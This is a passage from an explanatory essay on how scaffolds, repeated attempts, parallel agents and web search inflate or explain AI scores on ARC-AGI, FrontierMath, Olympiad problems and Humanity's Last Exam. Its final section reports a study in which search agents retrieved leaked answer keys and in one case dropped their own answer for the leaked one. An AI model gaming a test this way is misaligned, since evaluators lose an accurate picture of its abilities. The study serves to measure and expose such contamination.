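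Pang's *arc_agi* (2025) describes a system that did almost as well with only ten calls per puzzle. It keeps a library of Python programs, whereas Greenblatt's and Berman's systems started from scratch each time and had to rediscover a concept like gravity in every puzzle that used it. Pang first ran the system on the 1,000 public training puzzles, which added 538 programs to the library. For each test puzzle, the scaffold scored the library's programs on the examples, put two promising ones into the prompt and asked Grok 4 to write a better one. It then added the best new program to the library. This is a bit like training, except that the knowledge is stored in readable code and the model's weights stay the same.

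The startup Poetiq had the biggest success on ARC-AGI-2. Its solver has a model write code, runs and checks the code, has the model fix errors, and combines several independent runs (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). Poetiq announced preliminary results on 20 November 2025, and ARC Prize then verified a semi-private score of 54% for a version that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone.

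The cost rose from $0.81 per puzzle to about $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average, which seems too few to explain a 38-fold increase in cost unless "request" means something other than a call to the model. The article also reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's mode for using more compute on a question, scored 45% at $77.16 per puzzle. Poetiq therefore used its extra compute more effectively than Google did, at least on these puzzles.

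The next table compares the results. Kellogg (2025) reproduces Pang's costs in *Bluesky Thread*. The cost per puzzle for Berman's ARC-AGI-2 run is the leaderboard's total divided by 120 puzzles.

| Scaffold and model | Test | Model alone | With scaffold | Cost per puzzle with scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 43% | roughly $100 to $400 |
| Berman, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 14% | 53.6% | about $29 |
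| Pang, Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Berman, Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-1 | 66.7% | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| Pang, Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Berman, Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16.0% | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| Poetiq, Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | $30.57 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the scaffold multiplied GPT-4o's score by more than eight and Grok 4's by only about 1.2. These ratios are a poor way to compare how much scaffolds help weaker and better models, because a model that already solves two-thirds of the puzzles can't improve eightfold. The effect varies much less when measured by the share of failures fixed, which was between 31% and 46% of the puzzles the model got wrong alone for each search on ARC-AGI-1.

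On ARC-AGI-2, Pang fixed only 12% of Grok 4's failures and Berman 16%, while Poetiq fixed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's. The smaller gains with Grok 4 may partly reflect the choice of puzzles, since the designers removed evaluation tasks that had proved vulnerable to brute-force search, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

### Model, search or programmer

Greenblatt thought his result was evidence about the model. Chollet had said that language models don't really learn anything while answering. Greenblatt replied that one of three claims must be false:

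- A system needs at least a little learning on each puzzle to get a modest score on ARC-AGI.
- Choosing among about 6,000 programs doesn't count as learning.
- Language models never learn while answering.

He rejected the last one. If the 6,000 programs were random Python, none would work, so GPT-4o must have got close to the right rule from the examples in its prompt. ARC Prize estimates that a brute-force search would need over 100 million programs per puzzle to beat ARC-AGI-1, which supports this conclusion.

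He didn't think GPT-4o was good at these puzzles, though. He wrote that a smart person who saw only the text version could do substantially better. He also blamed many failures on problems other than reasoning, such as GPT-4o's very poor vision on grids and its tendency to place things one cell off.

Chollet gave more weight to the search. In remarks quoted in the comments on Greenblatt's post, he described this kind of system as program synthesis, in which a neural network guesses which programs to try and ordinary code checks them exactly. In his view, the guesses make the search manageable, but they are inexact and need to be checked.

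There is also a good case for crediting the programmer. Greenblatt, not GPT-4o, decided that the system would write thousands of programs, test them on the examples and fix the near misses. He also worked out how to describe grids to a model that could barely process them visually. He estimated that the early prompt would have needed about 43,000 programs to reach the 37% that his combination of prompts reached with 5,120. ARC Prize described the refinement scaffolds it had seen by late 2025 as specific to one domain. When challenged on this, Poetiq conceded that its ARC solver was specialised but said that the "meta system" behind it was meant for general use, a claim the ARC scores can't settle.

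Pang's result shows that the programmer's work accounts for only part of a system's score. He reused Berman's and Greenblatt's prompt with some additions, and scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 with ten calls per puzzle than Berman did with 500 or Greenblatt with thousands. His library probably helped, but he also had a newer model, as he acknowledged. Grok 4 alone scored higher than either of the 2024 systems.

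These results seem like good evidence that the models could often propose a right rule when given enough tries, but poor evidence that they could recognise it without help. Greenblatt's system recognised right rules mostly by testing them against the example pairs. It's harder to say how much the later loops added, because Berman and Pang don't report what Grok 4 would have scored if they had spent the same amount on plain majority voting. Some of the gain may just come from asking the model more times.

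### Later models without an outside scaffold

None of these leads lasted long. ARC Prize published Berman's 53.6% two days before OpenAI presented o3-preview. In 2025, ARC Prize listed the released o3 at 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at high effort, for $0.50 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro passed Berman's 79.6% in December 2025, three months after he announced that score, although the model cost about $3 more per puzzle.

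The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-2, where the models below had no outside scaffold unless the table names one.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berman's search with Grok 4 | September 2025 | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's search with Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $30.57 |
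| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | July 2026 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

GPT-5.2 Pro soon matched Poetiq's verified score. There's An AI For That, which collects developer-reported scores, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% on 11 December 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.2% on 5 February 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% two weeks later. Later in 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% even at its lowest effort setting, for $1.68 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4% for that model. DeepSeek's model, released a week later, beat Poetiq's score at less than 1/700 of the cost.

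Confluence Labs, another startup, also reported a high score, 97.9% at $11.77 per puzzle, with a system that uses language models to write programs. But that was on the public set, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores above.

Greenblatt argued in 2024 that benchmarks should allow expensive searches because they give advance warning. He wrote that if a system can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably do it for far less within a few years. Costs did fall, and faster than he or Ord expected.

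A model run without an outside scaffold can still do a lot of searching, because reasoning models propose, check and revise answers in their chains of thought. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, cite an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. They also expected AI companies to build general versions of the outside loops into their own products. The newer models may therefore have needed less help partly because they, or the services around them, already did what Greenblatt's script did.

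Newer models may also have been trained on more ARC material. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. ARC Prize concluded that the training data must have included a lot of ARC material, and said it couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. This makes it hard to compare Gemini 3 with GPT-4o, which may have been trained on much less of it. It is less of a problem for Poetiq's gain from 31% to 54%, because both scores come from the same model.

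## FrontierMath and the International Mathematical Olympiad

When OpenAI presented o3's ARC-AGI scores, it also announced that the model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, the research institute Epoch AI's test of several hundred original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a large integer or a complicated expression. A script can therefore grade the answer, and a guess is very unlikely to be right.

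### o3's 25% and Epoch's 10%

Six weeks after FrontierMath's release, o3 raised the record from 2% to 25%, which Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) called a step change. Fields Medalist Terence Tao had looked at some of the hardest problems and expected that AI would not solve them for several years.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it got the score. At the launch, Mark Chen attributed it to "aggressive test-time settings", meaning a lot of test-time compute. OpenAI also had a lower score for o3, of 10% or less. The two figures may follow the convention of OpenAI's earlier o1 charts, where, as Interconnects pointed out, solid bars showed accuracy with one answer per question and shaded parts showed a majority vote among 64 answers. If so, the 25% came from voting. o3's Codeforces rating, announced at the same event, came from a vote over an undisclosed number of samples.

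In April 2025 Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI had released to customers. It scored about 10%, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported. That is close to OpenAI's own lower figure from December, so the released model may not have been much worse at answering a question once. But the two tests differed in at least four ways that could have affected the score:

- OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold.
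- It may have allowed more test-time compute.
- It tested o3 on 180 problems from the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, while Epoch used 290 from the February 2025 version.
- It tested the prerelease o3, not the model that went on sale.

Epoch AI suggested the scaffold, the compute and the problem set as possible causes, and Crouse raised the difference in models.

The change in the problem set can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of the original 180 problems is 45. If the larger set kept those 45 and o3 solved none of the added problems, it would still have scored about 16%.

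Results from a smaller model, o3-mini, show how much the other conditions could matter. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that the same model scored 11% with Epoch's scaffold. Voting probably doesn't explain the gap, since OpenAI counted first attempts, and Python probably doesn't either, since Epoch's scaffold also lets models run it. Longer reasoning, better prompting or a different selection of problems could each have contributed. But OpenAI reported a score of 28% on the hardest problems, nearly as high as the overall score, while Epoch found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the others. It isn't clear why more compute would remove most of the difference between tiers.

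There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in the main set, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added later. If OpenAI had trained on that material, its models should do worse on what Epoch held back. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but they can't settle whether OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath material.

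### What repeated attempts can add

Epoch AI later measured how much GPT-5 gains from repeated attempts at FrontierMath by running it 32 times on each of the 290 main problems at medium reasoning effort (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025). The table gives its pass@k scores.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
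| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling helped less than the one before. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten of the unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Epoch estimated that GPT-5 would never get much past this level and would probably stay below 50%.

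Raising the token limit per attempt also made a small difference. GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1 million. It had hit the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so the higher limit can explain at most about three of the four percentage points, and the rest is presumably luck.

These results are relevant to the o3 dispute. With 20 attempts per problem, o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once, roughly double the 15% to 19% that Crouse gives as its score in Epoch's April test. A majority vote would have gained less, because it has to select an answer without the answer key. Voting alone therefore seems unlikely to have raised o3's score from 10% to 25%, though voting combined with longer reasoning or a better model could have.

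Web search helped more than extra attempts did. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other run had solved, while the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one. Counting every run of every system, models had solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, and Epoch guessed that the total would stay below 70% even if every system were rerun indefinitely.

Scaffolds had mixed results on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% both in its web app, with web search and code execution, and in Epoch's scaffold. The two runs solved somewhat different problems and together solved 17% of the problems. Google's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates several agents, scored 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%, according to AgentWiki, which drew the figures from newsletters.

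### Where FrontierMath stands in late 2026

Newer models have made much larger gains than those. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4 with Epoch's standard scaffold at maximum effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of the year.

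Part of the increase may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Eight months earlier, it had known of uncorrected errors in only 2% and had assumed 10% to be safe. Some problems that seemed out of reach for GPT-5 may have had the wrong answer recorded. The errors make Epoch's 70% ceiling less reliable, and scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

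The rules for the current version are public. A model can reason and run Python, with up to 30 seconds per call, and submits one answer per problem. It has a million tokens per problem, and the scaffold forces it to submit once it has used 660,000. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, so a score normally covers the other 41. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists these results:

| Model | Tier 4 (v2) | Problems solved, out of 41 |
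| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favours models that it ran at more settings. It tested its own models in its research environment or through its commercial interface, so the test conditions may differ from Epoch's. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI also changed some comparison scores in the post around the time of publication. These issues matter little for Astra, which missed only one problem.

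It solved that one soon afterwards. On 12 September 2026, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch considered Tier 4 saturated.

Epoch had already published a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time. AI had solved open problems before, but Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argued in *FrontierMath Erdős* that those demonstrations fell short of a systematic study. The new test fixes the problems and the budget in advance.

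GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the four other models in the first round solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and kept the results separate from the official score. Astra solved three more problems, but each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, above the $300 limit. Epoch spent over $220,000 across all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and 172 attempts at other problems failed. The 3% score therefore applies to a budget of $300 per problem and probably understates what Astra could do with more money.

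Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI's solutions are real mathematics however it obtained them, but readers can't infer a success rate from them unless OpenAI also discloses how many problems it tried and how much it spent.

### Olympiad results from 2024 to 2026

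AI scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can be compared with those of human contestants, who are all under 20. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for each set of three. They write full proofs by hand, and each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. AI scores rose from silver level to perfect in two years, but the evaluated systems also changed a great deal.

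| Year and system | Result | Time | Known conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 4 of 6 problems, silver level | Up to three days on a problem | People translated the problems; software checked the proofs |
| 2025, advanced Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 points, gold level | Contest time | Ordinary language; parallel reasoning |
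| 2025, experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 points, gold level | Contest time | Ordinary language; no tools; parallel reasoning |
| 2026, Celia (Huawei) | 42 points | A limit of unstated length | Received the problems after the human contestants sat the exam |
| 2026, dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 points | A limit of unstated length | As for Celia; no human intervention |

The 2024 entry had the least in common with a human contestant. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind kept training AlphaProof during the contest on variations of the problems that the system had generated. Because its weights were changing while it worked, the usual division between a fixed model and its scaffold is hard to apply. The systems solved one problem within minutes, took up to three days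 on others, and scored 28 points, one point below the gold threshold.

A year later, both companies used language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in English within the contest's time limits. South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* reported that this was the first time AI had passed the gold threshold. Google's system explored several lines of reasoning at once, and its instructions included general tips on approaching Olympiad problems. IMO graders marked its proofs, and Dawn quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. OpenAI announced its result separately, after three former medallists marked its proofs. Neither company disclosed how much compute it had used.

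Both systems missed the sixth problem, though five human contestants got perfect scores. Epoch AI rates that problem 9 for difficulty, two of the others 8, and the remaining three 7. The systems' score of five out of six therefore partly reflects that year's paper, in which one problem was much harder than most of the others.

As with o3, the version of Deep Think that Google released to customers in August 2025 differed from the one that produced the headline result. It was faster, but reached only bronze level on the same problems in Google's own tests.

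In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the app RedNote, announced perfect IMO scores, which seven of the 666 human contestants also achieved. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report, contains most of what they disclosed. Companies received the problems after the contestants had taken the exam and had to submit solutions within a specified time. Xiaohongshu said that it had strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The report doesn't give the time limit, the number of attempts, the tools or the compute.

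Huawei's entry may have been more than a single model answering on its own. An unsigned post, *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, describes it as an agent system built on the company's openPangu 2.0 Pro model and mentions "tool collaboration". (Xiaoyi is Celia's Chinese name.) The post is thin evidence, but if it's right, Huawei's result resembled the 2024 arrangement more than the headlines suggested.

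The investor Deedy Das also gave the 2026 problems to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. The test was unofficial, but the result makes it less likely that the two Chinese companies needed an unusual setup to get their scores.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro under two methods

In 2025, two groups of outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that anyone could use, on the same Olympiad problems.

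MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, used best-of-n selection, in which the model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Human graders marked only the winning proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models in the original test, with 13 out of 42 points (about 31%), six points short of a bronze medal.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a refinement loop around the same model and described it in a 2025 paper. It works like this:

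1. Gemini writes a proof, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own work. This also gives it a fresh allowance of reasoning tokens, since one allowance often isn't enough for an Olympiad problem.
3. With a different prompt, Gemini acts as a grader, goes through the proof line by line and lists the errors and unjustified steps.
4. It revises the proof in response to that list, and the grading starts again.
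5. The scaffold accepts a proof that passes the check five times in a row and abandons one that keeps failing.

This solved five of the six problems, which would be worth 35 points with full marks. In an early version, the researchers gave Gemini hints to try induction on one problem and coordinates on another, but they later got solutions without the hints. The loop also solved five problems with each of Grok 4 and GPT-5, for which the paper gives best-of-32 scores of 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

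| Model | Best of 32 proofs | Huang and Yang's loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% of points | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% of points | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% of points | 5 of 6 problems |

The difference probably arises because a selector can only choose among the proofs it has. If all 32 contain a gap, the best of them still loses points, whereas a loop can find the gap and fill it. The two groups used different prompts and graders and didn't match compute, so the comparison isn't well controlled. But the score difference is far too large for differences in grading to explain.

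The result is also evidence against Berman's doubt that a model could judge answers well without solved examples to test them against. Gemini judged Olympiad proofs well enough to raise a score from below bronze to gold level.

### Tao's objection to comparing medals

Tao made the general point on 19 July 2025, the day OpenAI announced its gold-level score. He argued that people treat an AI's ability as a single quantity, when it can vary enormously with the resources and help that the system gets and with how its makers report the results. To illustrate this, he imagined a human IMO team whose leader changes the rules. The students still write every proof themselves, yet a team that would have missed bronze under normal conditions might win gold. Most of the changes he listed have a counterpart in the AI results:

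| Change in Tao's imagined contest | Counterpart in the AI results |
| --- | --- |
| Students get days per problem instead of hours | AlphaProof in 2024 |
| The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form | The 2024 translations into formal language |
| Students may use computers, proof assistants or the internet | Lean in 2024 |
| The whole team works on one problem and shares its progress | Parallel reasoning in 2025, at least roughly |
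| The leader suggests promising approaches | Google's general tips; Huang and Yang's early hints |
| The leader submits only the best of several solutions | MathArena's choice among 32 proofs |
| A team that does badly withdraws and nobody hears of it | Unknown, since companies choose what to announce |

Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with each other or with human contestants without a controlled test whose rules the competitors didn't choose. He added that he wouldn't comment on self-reported results whose method hadn't been disclosed before the contest.

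His argument is strongest against the 2024 silver. A student with three days, a translator and a proof checker isn't taking the same exam, so the comparison with human silver medallists means little. The argument is weaker against the 2025 golds, where the systems kept to the time limit and read the original problems. But parallel reasoning is still a bit like entering a team as one contestant, and without compute figures nobody can tell how large the team was. Google's result is more reliable than OpenAI's because the IMO's graders marked it. The 2026 scores were also officially marked, at least in Xiaohongshu's case, but they are open to the same doubt because details about tools and compute are missing.

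The objection doesn't affect the validity of the proofs, even if AlphaProof took three days to find one. MathArena's result also stands, because a score below bronze is stronger evidence of the model's weakness when the format is generous. The gap between MathArena's score and Huang and Yang's is good evidence for Tao's claim, since both used the same model.

The gap between o3's 25% on FrontierMath and the 2% of earlier models may partly reflect differences in tools and test-time compute. Epoch's own scores are less affected by such differences because Epoch gives each model the same tools and token limit.

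The medals were also a reasonable sign of later progress. In July 2025, one expert in the South China Morning Post's report expected AI to help solve open research problems within a year. Within that time, AI systems were solving some of Erdős's open problems.

A test in October 2026 came closer to the controlled conditions that Tao wanted. First Proof (2026) gave five systems the same ten research problems, with 24 hours and no human input, and had 30 experts mark the anonymised answers. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, so the two extra problems cost about $926 each. In the previous round, which used different problems, ProofCouncil had solved seven for $3,200, as many as Astra now solved without it.

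## Web search and combined models on Humanity's Last Exam

Web search let ChatGPT Agent solve FrontierMath problems that no other system had solved. It can add far more to a score on a broad test of expert knowledge. The best-known such test is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, the rest need a short exact answer, and roughly 14% include an image. Contributors had to avoid questions that a simple search could answer, and the organisers rejected those that leading models got right. The low early scores, such as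 8.0% for o1, were therefore partly by design.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers but wouldn't by itself suggest AGI, since the exam doesn't test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. The headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) nevertheless linked a high score to the first signs of AGI.

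### Grok 4 and the first 50%

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), presents a version called Grok 4 Heavy as the first model to score 50% on HLE. Heavy runs several Grok 4 agents in parallel on the same question, and they can run Python code and search the internet. The announcement later gives the exact score as 50.7%, on only the questions without images. Heavy scored 44.4% on the full exam. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports two lower scores for the ordinary Grok 4.

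| System | Questions | Score | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, no tools | All 2,500 | 25.4% | |
| Grok 4 with Python and web search | All 2,500 | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with the same tools | All 2,500 | 44.4% | 5.8 points |
| Grok 4 Heavy, with the same tools | Text-only | 50.7% | 6.3 points |

About half of the difference between 25.4% and 50.7% came from the tools, and slightly less than a quarter came from the parallel agents. The remaining quarter came from leaving out the image questions, which made the exam easier for Grok.

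Heavy must have done very badly on the image questions. The text-only set has 2,158 questions, which leaves 342 with images. If both of Heavy's scores come from the same run, it got about 1,110 questions right on the full exam, and about 1,094 of those were text-only. It therefore got about 16 image questions right, or 5%.

Tools helped Grok 4 much more than they helped its rivals. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, they raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 21.6% to 26.9% and o3's from 21% to 24.9%. Grok 4 led Gemini by 3.8 points without tools and 11.7 with them. xAI attributes Grok 4's larger gain to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and which xAI used to teach Grok 4 when to run code and what to search for. If that's right, some of the gain comes from the model's training, because a search engine helps a model more if the model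 has practised using it. But xAI didn't report separate scores for Python and web search, and a model that searches the web may also find the exam's answers there.

xAI disclosed less about the parallel agents. The announcement includes a demonstration with three agents working for ten minutes, but it doesn't give the number behind the HLE score or explain how Heavy turned several answers into one. Customers could at least buy Heavy straight away, unlike o3-preview. It came with a subscription at $300 a month, compared with $30 for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model*.

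Public accounts often left out these distinctions. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported xAI's claim that it had the top-scoring model on HLE. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* listed Heavy's 44.4% as a score without tools, although xAI's chart was for runs with Python and internet access. Musk said that Grok 4 was better than advanced graduate students in every subject, a claim that an average over a hundred subjects can't support. He conceded that it sometimes lacked common sense and hadn't yet made any scientific discoveries.

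Thompson, who writes a newsletter on AI progress, had suggested that a model was probably a superintelligence if it scored above 50% on HLE and above 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the day of the launch, Thompson (2025) judged in *Special edition* that these conditions were very close to being met. But Heavy scored above 50% on HLE only when the image questions were excluded.

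### Zoom's combination of other companies' models

On 10 December 2025, the video-conferencing company Zoom announced a record of 48.1% on the full exam. The previous best was 45.8%, which Google had reported for Gemini 3 Pro with tools. Zoom had no history of training large language models, so the announcement surprised many people.

In *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam*, Zoom's chief technology officer, Xuedong Huang (2025), describes a system that combined Zoom's own small language models with open and commercial models from other companies. The models proposed lines of reasoning, then challenged one another's and refined them. A verification stage then reviewed all their output and chose an answer. A component called the Z-scorer selected or improved the outputs. Huang called this approach "explore–verify–federate" and wrote that it pursued the most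 promising lines of reasoning instead of generating very long ones.

This is too vague to reproduce. Huang praised OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but didn't say how much each contributed, how many calls the system made per question or what it cost. Without those figures, nobody outside Zoom can tell whether mixing different companies' models worked better than asking Gemini 3 Pro several times and choosing among its answers.

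The gain was too small to suggest that mixing models was especially powerful. Zoom's lead of 2.3 points was about 58 questions, and each score has a sampling error of about one point. Grok 4 Heavy had gained 5.8 points from parallel copies of a single model, though from a lower starting point and with an unknown amount of compute. Poetiq had gained 23 points on ARC-AGI-2, which may be partly because ARC-AGI-2 tasks come with solved examples to test answers against and HLE questions don't.

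Griffin (2026), in *Zoom AI smashes the world’s best AI models*, collected reactions to Zoom's claim. Max Rumpf, an AI engineer, complained that Zoom had strung together calls to other companies' models and then claimed the record. He called the method smart and recommended it for most applications, but objected that Zoom hadn't trained the model and had obscured this in its tweet. He also thought Zoom's customers would benefit more from better search over their call transcripts. Ryan Pream, the founder of Exoria AI, dismissed the result as noise from a harness around someone else's model.

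The developer Hongcheng Zhu defended Zoom by comparing the evaluation to contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Competitors there know they need to combine several models to win, and Zhu thought the same was probably true of getting the top score on an AI evaluation. Huang treated the combination as the achievement, writing that Zoom had surpassed the limits of any single model.

Both sides have a point, because they disagree mostly about who deserves credit. Rumpf's complaint about the tweet doesn't apply to Huang's longer post, which described the use of outside models and thanked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for making the result possible. The score is evidence that Zoom's engineers could get a little more out of existing models than Google had got out of its own, but not that Zoom could build a comparable model.

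Huang's claim about the limits of single models was out of date within a day, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 50.0%. Zoom raised its score to 53.0% on 29 December with a system that sent questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, according to UC Today's *Zoom Claims AI Crown with Benchmark Victory Over OpenAI and Google* (2026). That is the earliest score above 50% on the full exam in Zoom's list, so the forecast by Phan and colleagues came true two days before its deadline. Claude Opus 4.6 passed Zoom's score by 0.1 points on 5 February, so the lead Zoom gained by combining existing models lasted a few weeks, as similar leads had on the ARC tests.

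### How a search tool can find the answer key

The organisers of HLE kept a private set of questions to detect overfitting, but published the exam's 2,500 questions and answers so that anyone could run the test. A system with web access may therefore find the exam itself when it searches. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, which had helped to create HLE, named and measured this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025).

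The researchers tested three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, because its interface let them block websites and filter pages by date. They ran the agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and recorded every source. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. A simple script identified these cases by looking for the benchmark's name in the source's web address.

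| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

In one case, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and submitted that instead. Users must request access to the official HLE dataset, but other people had uploaded open copies. Some uploaders had also removed the canary string, a piece of marker text that helps developers keep a test out of their training data.

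On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. The contaminated questions might simply have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points, which is much better evidence than the original gaps that the agents had been using the leaked answers.

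The effect on the total score was small. Sonar Pro found a copy for 84 HLE questions, and 15% of 84 is about 13 questions, or half a percentage point on the full exam. If every leaked answer had corrected a wrong response, the total would have risen by 3.4 points. That is more than Zoom's winning margin in December, so leaks of this size could decide a record. They are much less likely to explain most of Grok 4's 13-point gain from tools, although the study didn't cover Grok, which uses a different search system.

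Hugging Face isn't the only place where the answers could appear, however. The researchers ran the agents under several other restrictions to see how much the rest of the web contributed:

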